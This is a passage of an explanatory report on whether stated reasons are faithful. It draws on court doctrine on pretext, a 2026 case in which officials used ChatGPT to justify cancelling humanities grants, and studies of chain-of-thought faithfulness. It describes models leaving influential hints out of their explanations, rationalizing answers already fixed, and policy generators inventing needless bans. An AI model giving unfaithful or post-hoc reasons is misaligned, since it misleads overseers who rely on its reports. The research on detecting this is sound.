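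In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five justices held that Ross had weighed the evidence reasonably. A different group of five held that his reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. Willamette Law Online's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) lists only Chief Justice Roberts in both majorities. In this report's terms, the Court found the reason adequate but unfaithful.

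Lawyers call such a reason a *pretext*. The evidence of pretext came mainly from the department's own files. Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, and the early documents contain no hint that he was considering voting rights. His director of policy didn't know why he wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director asked two offices that deal with immigration and security to request the question, and neither would. Staff then suggested the Justice Department's civil rights division, which showed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. The division's letter drew heavily on material from Ross's own department, and the Justice Department later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

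The majority admitted that no single step was improper. The evidence is persuasive because the proposed source of the request kept changing while the decision stayed the same. This is close to an accidental counterfactual test. If Ross had wanted the question because of the Voting Rights Act, his staff would hardly have started with offices that don't enforce it.

Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought this proved at most that Ross had other reasons as well. The majority agreed that other reasons alone wouldn't have invalidated the decision, since officials routinely have political motives they don't mention. The two sides disagreed about whether the voting-rights reason had played any part. So even at its most suspicious, the Court required only a weak kind of faithfulness. An official may leave out most of her reasons, as long as the one she gives actually influenced her decision.

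### Why judges rarely ask what officials were thinking

Courts normally presume that officials acted properly and assess them on their written explanation. The Supreme Court regards an inquiry into officials' motives as a serious intrusion into the work of another branch of government. Justice Thomas also worried that opponents of any policy could use accusations of pretext to subject officials to questioning and delay. His example was a 2015 order on internet regulation. Critics had attributed it to White House pressure, based on evidence much like that against Ross.

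Courts can allow officials to be questioned about their reasons in two situations. The first is when there is no explanation from the time of the decision, as in Overton Park, where testimony might be the only way to find out why the Secretary had approved the road. The second is when there is a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". In the census case, the trial judge allowed questioning before the challengers had made that showing, and the justices thought this premature. But the judge had also ordered the government to complete its record, and the 12,000 pages that followed largely justified the questioning after the fact, an irony Thomas pointed out. Ross himself never had to testify.

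When judges can decide a case without examining motives, they do. SCOTUSblog reported that the Department of Homeland Security had agreed to prepare the memo ending DACA before it received the Attorney General's legal advice, which made the advice look like a formality. The justices struck the decision down without ruling on this, because Duke's reason was inadequate even when taken at face value. Someone reviewing a machine-written rule would do well to start the same way, by checking whether the stated reason fits the rule and adequately supports it. Both checks are easy, and a rule that fails either needs repair whether or not its reason is faithful.

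### A better reason for the same result

Justice Black pointed out the doctrine's weakness in his 1943 dissent, where he said the Court was merely requiring the SEC "to use more words". The SEC then gave a longer explanation and won, in an opinion by Justice Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent. Justice Jackson protested that this made judicial review "a hopeless formality". He also found the new reason suspicious, because the Court had deferred to the SEC's accumulated experience while describing managers' trading during a reorganization as a problem the SEC had never faced before.

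In the DACA case, the government and Justice Kavanaugh made a similar complaint. They argued that Nielsen was in charge and had given her reasons, so requiring a new decision before anyone could consider them would be pointless. According to the Federalist Society, Kavanaugh thought her memo gave a reasonable explanation for the decision and that the Court should have judged the case on it.

The majority replied that a new decision gives the public a chance to respond to the new reasons, and that courts and challengers can't do their work if the justification keeps changing. Eidelson (2020), in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, also defends the refusal to consider Nielsen's memo, though he had co-written a brief for the challengers. Later events give the defenders some support. The census went ahead without the citizenship question, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought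 the remaining lawsuits were probably moot. The administration that had tried to end DACA left office with the program still running. Two prominent cases can't show how often agencies rewrite the reason and keep the same decision, but they show that sending a decision back can change the result, especially when time is short.

Another weakness is that the agency compiles the record that judges use to check it. A 2001 ruling, quoted in vLex's *Camp v. Pitts*, describes the record "as assembled by the agency". An agency that left out embarrassing emails would look better than one that kept everything. Challengers can ask a court to order a complete record, but in the census case they did so because Ross had filed an extra memo admitting that he had considered the question long before the Justice Department's request. Without that admission, the first version of the record might have stood.

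The doctrine may also be less secure than its age suggests. Pierce points out that the Supreme Court relied on it as recently as 2025, but its modern form goes well beyond the text of the Administrative Procedure Act. In 1935, eleven years before Congress passed that Act, the Court upheld an agency's decision because the agency's lawyer could offer a plausible theory for it. Pierce wants to keep the stricter modern version, because otherwise each new president could reverse the last one's policies without evidence. His argument holds even if the stated reasons aren't the real ones, as long as a president who can't find good reasons is unable to act.

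### People invent reasons too

It may seem unfair to expect faithful reasons from a machine when people are bad at giving them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about position directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, much as an onlooker would.

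In later experiments on *choice blindness*, researchers asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily explained the choice, sometimes with details found only in the face they had rejected. One said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. In a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, 160 people rated how much they agreed with moral statements, and the researchers secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. About 69% accepted at least one reversed statement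 as their own view.

These are small, quick choices, and the stocking experiment was bound to produce bad explanations because the stockings were identical. An official who spends months on a regulation has more to report and more documents to remind her. Still, nobody has a good reason to think that officials are immune to the same mistake.

Most of the legal tests would work even if officials had no insight into their own minds. A court can read a document to see whether an agency gave a reason in 2017, and use logic to decide whether a reason covers airbags. The finding of pretext in the census case rested on dates, emails and what people did, not on Ross's account of his own thinking. The doctrine is well suited to catching people who know that their stated reason isn't the real one, because they tend to leave evidence while they look for a better reason to give.

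The courts' approach is poorly suited to sincere mistakes. An official who believes that she chose a contractor on price, when in fact she chose the last one she read about, leaves no incriminating emails. She gives her reason at the time of the decision, the record supports it and she would repeat it under oath. Language models may well make the same kind of mistake, since a model can write a false reason without anything resembling a plan to deceive. The remedy is the method the psychologists used. They discovered the effect of position by comparing how often shoppers chose each position, rather than by questioning them more closely. That comparison is impossible for a single decision by a cabinet secretary, but anyone who has kept the right material can make it for a policy generator in an afternoon.

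### What a policy generator's record should hold

Each legal test corresponds to a question about an AI-generated rule, and an investigator can answer that question only if the system has saved the right records.

| Legal test | Leading case | Question about the rule | What the system must save |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason is the decision-maker's own | *Chenery* | Did the generator or the approver give this reason? | The original output, and the approver's name and comments |
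| The reason dates from the decision | *Overton Park*, *Regents* | Did it exist when the rule took effect? | The time of every draft, approval and change |
| The record supports the reason | *Camp v. Pitts* | Does what the generator read bear it out? | The request, the full prompt and the trusted context |
| The reason deals with obvious alternatives | *State Farm* | Would a narrower rule have served the same purpose? | The tools' documentation and any rejected drafts |
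| The reason isn't a pretext | *Department of Commerce* | Does the rule change when the reason no longer applies? | The model version and settings, to run it again |

The full prompt includes the developer's instructions and any example policies as well as the user's request. In the room-booking example, an investigator who had only the request would accept the stated reason for the ban on cancellations. An investigator who also had the example policies could remove them, run the generator again on the same request and on one that requires a cancellation, and check whether the ban still appeared. Because a model's output can vary between runs, the investigator should run each version many times and compare how often the ban appears.

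Drafts matter for the same reason that the early emails mattered in the census case. If Sapien's review step changes the rules, only the first draft will show that the model wrote the rationale for different rules. Discarded policies belong in the record too. A company could use a model to look for a presentable rationale, which was the director of policy's job in the census case. It could generate ten policies, keep the one with the most respectable reasons and delete the rest, and nobody reading the remaining policy could tell.

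A separate program should save all this automatically, so that neither the generator nor the company's lawyers choose what goes in. This would avoid much of the trouble courts have with records that agencies assemble themselves, though the company would still control the program. The log could also hold private email addresses or an employee's requests, so it needs limits on who can read it and for how long. Recording the model's version is of little use once the supplier has withdrawn that version, so for rules that last for years, a company would have to run its counterfactual tests early or arrange to keep the model.

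The courts' reluctance to investigate officials' motives shouldn't extend to policy generators. Thomas defended the presumption that officials act properly partly by noting that they swear an oath and belong to an equal branch of government. Neither is true of a policy generator, and it can be run again without taking a cabinet secretary away from her work. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, argue that existing law already supports this kind of scrutiny for government agencies. An agency that relies on a mathematical model has to explain the model's assumptions and defend its method. By the same logic, they think, an agency that uses a language model to write regulations should have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable.

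### Asking the model later

Suppose a rule causes trouble, and an administrator pastes it into a chat window and asks the model why it wrote the rule. The model writes its answer after the rule, from whatever the administrator has pasted in, so the answer can't have influenced the rule. If the administrator supplies only the rule, the model has less to work from than Nielsen, who had Duke's memo and the department's files. Restoring the whole original prompt and output gives the model much more to work from, but its answer is still a reason supplied afterwards and needs checking against the record like any other.

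The choice that the judges gave Nielsen's department works well for AI-written policies. If the log contains a reason for the rule, a later answer can usefully expand on it, just as the Comptroller could say more about the need for a bank. If the later answer contains a new reason, the administrator should treat it as an argument for a new policy and have the generator write one. A policy generator can do this in minutes, while an agency may need months, so the complaint that a fresh decision is an empty formality has less force. But because fresh decisions take so little effort, someone could repeat them until a convenient reason turns up, so the log should keep every attempt.

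### When a person approves the policy

Once a person approves a generated policy, there may be two decision-makers with different reasons. For example, a generator might forbid an agent to send email because the task doesn't call for any, and an administrator might approve the ban because auditors are visiting that week. When the auditors leave, the administrator's reason no longer applies, even if the generator's still does. Someone deciding whether to keep the rule needs the administrator's reason, while someone trying to predict what the generator will write next needs the generator's. The record should keep the two separate, and it shouldn't present the generator's stated reason as the administrator's just because she approved the policy.

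Under *Chenery*, courts judge a decision by the reason on which the person or body with authority acted. An administrator can adopt a reason that a model drafted, as the SEC eventually adopted its lawyers' argument, but adopting it involves considering it. Ascher and Lewis discuss a government proposal that would have given a person twelve minutes to review each AI-written plan to repeal regulations. They argue that officials who rubber-stamp such a plan have given up their duty to deliberate, and risk a finding that their reason was contrived. An agent's policy would probably get less than twelve minutes of review. A record of what the approver saw, how long it was on the screen and what she changed would help show whether she had considered the reason and adopted it.

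## What happened when officials relied on machine-written reasons?

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, museums and other humanities organizations. To help choose which grants to cancel, two officials had asked ChatGPT for one-sentence reasons. Grantees and scholarly associations sued, and in May 2026 a federal judge in New York declared the cancellations unlawful. The case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, shows in unusual detail what officials do with machine-written reasons, because the two officials' prompts and spreadsheets came out in the lawsuit and both had to testify under oath.

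### The question they asked

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) normally awards grants slowly. Outside experts read each application, staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the chair decides. One official who had worked there for about two decades could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, and those he described involved grantees who had broken the terms.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office and rated each one high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to DEI and related subjects. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body inside the White House. According to McMahon's (2026) *Opinion and Order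 Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants.

Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted short descriptions from the staff's spreadsheet into ChatGPT, each with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then explaining. Fox didn't define DEI, and he admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

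The prompt was a bad way to get a reason. Almost any humanities project relates to culture or identity, so the words "at all" made a yes likely. The prompt also asked for the verdict first, so the model was explaining an answer it had already given. The 120-character limit allowed about twenty words, which left no room to weigh anything.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for connecting it with DEI |
|---|---|
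| Digitizing recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | It describes the industry's influence on city officials |
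| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction | The event had a significant effect on Black civil rights |

The first four reasons are inadequate on any ordinary understanding of DEI. The one about plastics only summarizes the project and adds the tag "#DEI". Anyone could reject all four without knowing how ChatGPT works. The reason for the documentary does identify something the officials were looking for, but its problem turned out to be legal.

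### A reviewer who could see the mistakes but not stop them

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff's ratings, and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written any of the explanations.

He objected anyway. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the rationales, he agreed that several made no sense. One concerned a project to digitize a medical library's flap books, which have paper parts that readers can lift. ChatGPT had connected the project with DEI because it promoted "inclusivity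 in digitization efforts". McDonald said that this mischaracterized the grant.

The written reasons helped a reader who knew the subject. McDonald could see from a single sentence that something had gone wrong, and he could not have learned that from a yes alone. But Fox and Cavanaugh ignored his objection, which they were free to do, so it had no effect.

The grantees had even less chance to object, because they never got ChatGPT's reasons. Fox sent them a form letter with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the agency was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It cited an executive order about shrinking the federal bureaucracy and didn't mention DEI. A historian of Roman law could easily have answered the claim that her project was about DEI, but she had no way of knowing about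 it.

DOGE marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't go on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT could get a grant cancelled. DOGE also cancelled more than 300 grants without that label, and McMahon found that it had chosen them because they dated from the Biden administration. Only about 40 of the Biden-era grants survived, many of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington.

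### What the first record left out

The government at first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision. They contained no selection criteria and nothing about keyword searches, AI or DOGE's role. Relying partly on the Supreme Court's decision about the census citizenship question, McMahon ordered the government to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to question the officials. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

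They included the ChatGPT spreadsheet and another that Fox had made before he first met the NEH's leaders. For that one, he had searched the grant descriptions for words including "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants". This is strong evidence that Fox was already looking for grants to cancel when he asked ChatGPT to explain why they might relate to DEI. He testified that he used ChatGPT for that purpose.

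Some evidence was probably lost, because the officials had used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete themselves. McMahon refused to penalize the government for this, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and hadn't proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court. The plaintiffs were lucky that the important reasons were in spreadsheets. If Fox had asked his questions in a chat that he then deleted, and sent McDonald only a list of grants, it would have been much harder for a court to discover how DOGE had chosen the grants.

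### Was ChatGPT only an intermediary step?

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". The government's lawyers argued that he had used ChatGPT only to pull relevant context from the descriptions and to inform the rationales, and that any sorting by viewpoint was therefore ChatGPT's doing, not the government's.

The first half of this argument has some merit. A program that picks out files for a person to read is less worrying than one whose answers settle the matter, and an official who used ChatGPT to make a first selection and then studied each application could fairly say that the decision was her own. But neither Fox nor the government could point to a single grant that Fox had kept after reviewing ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. A very accurate tool could explain the lack of such cases, but ChatGPT had connected Dutch colonial architecture with DEI.

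The second half of the argument fails whether or not anyone reviewed the answers. McMahon pointed out that DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt and set the criterion, then used the results. She held that when the government adopts a machine's classifications in an official action, they become the government's own for constitutional purposes. She compared the excuse to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT after filing a brief full of invented cases.

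Under *Chenery*, adopting a reason involves considering it, but under McMahon's ruling officials can adopt a reason, and be responsible for it, merely by copying it. An official who pastes in a machine's reason without reading it is therefore to blame if the reason is unlawful, but shouldn't get credit for having thought about the question.

### Did the reasons report what drove ChatGPT's answers?

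McMahon's two accounts of ChatGPT's reasons are hard to reconcile. In one passage, she suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied grounds for cancelling grants because it inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted them, which would make the reasons unfaithful. In another, she assumes the reasons were faithful, writing that in hundreds of instances the rationale makes clear that ChatGPT classified a grant solely because it involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait.

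Settling the matter would take a counterfactual test, such as comparing ChatGPT's answers for the Colfax documentary with and without the word "Black" in the description. The case includes a rough version of this test. ChatGPT answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, on the grounds that it would recognize their contributions. It answered no for a program in which veterans, serving soldiers and people from West Texas would discuss books about war, on the grounds that it "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that ethnicity made the difference. It probably did, but the descriptions differed in other ways too. For example, the first mentioned recognizing people's service, which might prompt a yes by itself.

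The ruling doesn't depend on the answer. Fox testified that he agreed with many of ChatGPT's classifications, and gave his own reasons. He thought the Colfax documentary was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". His testimony and his keyword searches were evidence of what the officials were doing, and neither required anyone to trust a language model's explanation of its own classifications.

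### What the judge decided, and what she left open

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds.

The first was freedom of speech. The First Amendment prevents the government from withdrawing a benefit because it dislikes the recipient's viewpoint or political associations, and McMahon found that DOGE had withdrawn grants for both reasons. The government argued that it has no duty to pay for every kind of expression. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants, but these grants had already been awarded, and Congress had specifically told the NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures.

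The second ground was equal protection, which the Fifth Amendment requires of the federal government. DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. The government denied this and said it was rewarding merit and cutting waste. McMahon found no evidence that DOGE had compared the merits of any projects.

The third was lack of authority. Congress gave power over NEH grants to the agency's chair, not to DOGE. McDonald's name was on the letters, but DOGE had made the decision.

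She left undecided whether the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious", the usual complaint under the Administrative Procedure Act against a badly reasoned decision. The plaintiffs had argued that they were, but recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants. She did not need to settle the question because the plaintiffs had already won everything they could get.

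McMahon wrote that it didn't matter whether ChatGPT's reasons were coherent. Even a careful, well-informed list of projects that really did promote DEI would have had the same constitutional defects, which limits what we can learn from the case about reasons. The ruling doesn't settle how much human review a machine-written reason needs, or whether an agency can rely on one that a person has checked properly.

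Ascher and Lewis's reading of existing administrative law would fill that gap. The NEH officials would have failed its standards, because Fox couldn't explain how the model had interpreted the central term in his prompt.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from ending the same grants again on the same or similar grounds. She didn't order it to pay the money immediately, and claims for payment under the grant agreements may have to go to a different court. The scholarly associations also have a separate appeal about closed NEH offices and eliminated programs, which doesn't concern the use of ChatGPT. ACLS (2026), the association that gave the case its name, announced after the ruling that a federal appeals court would hear argument in that appeal on May 29.

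In a related case, a federal appeals court in California ruled that canceling research grants to University of California scholars, including some NEH grants, probably violated the First Amendment. McMahon relied on that decision when she treated DEI as a viewpoint. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). This leaves the appeals court's decision in place but doesn't mean that the justices agree with it.

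### From cancelling grants to writing regulations

Other federal plans would use AI on rules that apply to everyone. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that DOGE had built a tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations and identify roughly half for elimination. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the department's top lawyer had told staff the rules only had to be "good enough".

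Unlike the grant cancellations at the NEH, these plans would go through the usual notice and comment, which gives outsiders a chance to find a bad reason before it does harm. If DOGE had had to publish its reason for cancelling the Boston Pops grant, somebody would surely have pointed out the problem.

But public comments can't make up for hasty review inside the agency, such as the twelve minutes per plan that Ascher and Lewis criticize. Outsiders can judge whether a published reason is adequate, but they can't see whether the official who signed it thought about it or what the model read before writing it. Speed makes this worse because people who know a subject well enough to spot a subtle mistake have limited time, and an agency that can draft rules in minutes could easily produce more than they can read.

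### What carries over to AI agents

At the NEH, ChatGPT acted more like a policy enforcer than a policy generator. People supplied a rule in English, and the model decided whether each case fell under it, much as Google Cloud's semantic governance service does for tool calls. The rule was vague, and the people responsible had not settled what it covered. An administrator who tells such a service to block "anything related to confidential matters" could get similar results, including a fluent reason for every block.

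It is just as easy to ask a policy generator the same one-sided question, whether a tool could pose any risk at all. The generator will find a risk, since email can leak data and almost any file might matter to somebody. Asking what would go wrong if the agent had the tool, and what would go wrong if it didn't, makes a needless ban harder to justify.

McDonald's position suggests two further precautions. Reviewers should know which of a policy's reasons a model wrote, because they may otherwise assume that a colleague looked at the underlying documents. A reviewer's refusal should also take effect. Software can ensure this more reliably than an office can, by holding new permissions until they are approved, as Progent does.

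The legal grounds in the NEH case mostly don't apply to a person's rules for her own AI agent, because they limit the government's power over people. She doesn't need a good reason to forbid the agent to email her brother, and she can let a model choose the rules because the email account is hers. DOGE, by contrast, had no authority over the grants. A public agency whose AI agent handled benefit claims would be much closer to the NEH case, and a company whose agent refused refunds to customers of one religion could be breaking discrimination laws that apply to businesses.

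A bad restriction is also usually easier to undo when it applies only to a user's own agent. If a policy wrongly blocks an email, the user can have the policy rewritten in a few minutes. By contrast, one professor in the NEH case said that her grant had required her to take a year's leave from her job, and DOGE cancelled the grant about four weeks before it was due to start. By the time McMahon ruled, the whole year had passed.

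## Do models' stated reasons report what drove their decisions?

Nobody tested whether ChatGPT's stated reasons for flagging humanities grants were its real ones, but researchers have run many similar tests on other questions. A language model computes each word from billions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers can't read the cause of an answer directly. Instead, they change something, such as a line in the prompt or a sentence of the model's reasoning, and check whether the model's explanation accounts for what happens to the answer.

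### Planted hints

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint suggesting a particular answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the two best-known studies of this kind. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as a supposed expert's opinion could change models' answers without being mentioned in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer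 explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

Young then tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the prompt. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

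| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the prompt gives this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

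Individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had almost nothing to do with model size. The kind of hint mattered more. Models usually acknowledged hints that looked like cheating but often didn't mention hints that applied ordinary social pressure. Young also cites a logic-puzzle experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

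That last result is a bad sign for policy generators, because most of what influences them is meant to help. If Conseca's generator copies a ban from an example policy in its prompt, it may not mention the example, just as DeepSeek-R1 did not always mention useful hints.

The results also depend on whether the researcher checks the chain of thought or the final answer. With a cruder test that searched for keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to list their influences, so leaving the hint out of the final answer was hardly dishonest. But a policy generator's stated reason is part of its final output, so an auditor who saves only that reason and discards the chain of thought may be keeping the less informative of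 the two.

### Asking whether there was a hint

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower rate. Eleven models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of ordinary trials, but when asked in a follow-up question whether they had noticed one, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them.

The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The 20.7% covers every trial with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it. One model correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product, even though a tag marked a different option as verified, and the study recorded this as a failure to mention the hint. But an explanation can be faithful without mentioning things that had no effect on the answer. Across all conditions, models mentioned the hint in 899 of the 1,281 cases in which they followed it, although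 those cases include trials in which the prompt told them to report any hints.

The 99.4% figure is doubtful for a different reason. The follow-up question mentioned hints, suggested answers and metadata, which made it easy for models to say yes. In a control experiment, Mehta told models to check for hints when there were none, and counted reports of a hint in 68.2% of the responses. Some of those responses may have been counted wrongly, because the automatic count looked for words such as "hint" and "notice", which also appear in a response saying that the model noticed no hints.

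The study's totals are also hard to reconcile. Models denied noticing the hint in only about thirty follow-ups, but the breakdown of outcomes lists 317 cases in which a model followed a hint, didn't mention it and then denied it. Both figures could be right if those models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them. That would be the most worrying result in the study, because an administrator who asks a model about an old rule wants to know what influenced it.

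### How much is noise?

The result of a hint test depends on who judges whether an explanation acknowledges the hint. When Young replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models, the overall acknowledgement rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was nearly twice the one Chen and colleagues reported, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage from any of these studies is therefore weak evidence of how often a model's reasons are faithful. Comparisons within one study by one judge are more useful.

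Models' answers also vary from run to run and can change with small changes in wording, so Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that researchers shouldn't treat single runs as definitive evidence of faithfulness. Young ran each question only once without a hint. If the model would have switched answers anyway, the hint didn't cause the switch, and leaving it out of the chain of thought was correct.

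Changing a patient's gender can seem to affect a model's answers when a simple paraphrase would change them about as often. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, while merely paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the paper's reanalysis of an earlier medical study that had found models sensitive to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same method did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

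Young's data allow a rough estimate of how much chance contributed to the hint results. The sixth hint added no text and only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list. It produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If chance produced that many switches with every hint, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches in the table's first row but only about 6% of the 3,232 in the last. The 35.5% for hints about an earlier conversation is therefore probably too low. But chance can't explain most of the omissions, and the Stanford professor's opinion changed many answers without being mentioned.

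### Cutting and editing the chain of thought

Hints show what an explanation leaves out. To find out whether the text that remains does any work, researchers interfere with the text itself.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out the basic methods in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a model's chain of thought short and made it answer at once, or inserted a mistake and let it continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably reached it before the change. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, presumably because they could do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

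They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to test whether the model merely benefited from extra computing time, and paraphrased it, to test whether the exact wording carried hidden information. The dots didn't improve accuracy and the paraphrases did about as well as the originals, so the tests showed no sign of either effect in that model.

If the answer stays the same after these cuts, the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it, but the reasoning may still be true. Lanham and colleagues accept that after-the-fact reasoning can be faithful, but point out that there are more ways for it to be unfaithful.

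*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several automatic tests of faithfulness with human labels for about 1,300 chains of thought. One test removes each step in turn and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes. A large change is supposed to show that the model was using its steps. This test scored 0.349 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement with the human labels, so it would have done better with its verdicts reversed.

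Their explanation is plausible. A model that has solved a problem can still reach the answer when one step is missing. A rationalization built around a particular answer may no longer support that answer once a step is removed, which makes it look as if the model depended on the rationalization.

Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in cases where they had planted a hint, which gave them evidence besides a reader's opinion that the reasoning was unfaithful. This matters because Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading, so unreliable human labels could otherwise explain the reversal. A company shouldn't certify its policy generator's reasons with a step-removal score alone.

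The best detector in their comparison, another language model that read the reasoning, scored 0.782. It scored 0.830 when the answer was correct but only 0.679 when the answer was wrong, and 69% of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers. The reasons given for a bad safety rule may likewise be harder to check than those given for a good one.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), however, found no consistent link between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct. It also found that final answers were less faithful to the reasoning when the model was less certain of them, across every model and dataset it tested. If this holds for policies, reasons will be least trustworthy when the request is vague, which is when a reader most needs to know how the generator interpreted it.

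### Answers fixed before the reasoning starts

Even a rationale written before the policy, as Sapien's appears to be, may have no influence on the rules. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked inside models for signs of a decision made before the first word of reasoning.

They gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each word. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They averaged them separately for the questions that the model went on to answer yes and those it went on to answer no, then subtracted one average from the other:

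w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, *w*, is a direction that separates activations that precede a yes from those that precede a no. On new questions, the researchers measured how closely the activations lined up with *w* and used that to predict the final answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the predictions scored above 0.9 for nearly every model on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, logical deduction, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. The models also gained most from written reasoning on this task, so they were probably still working out the answer as they wrote.

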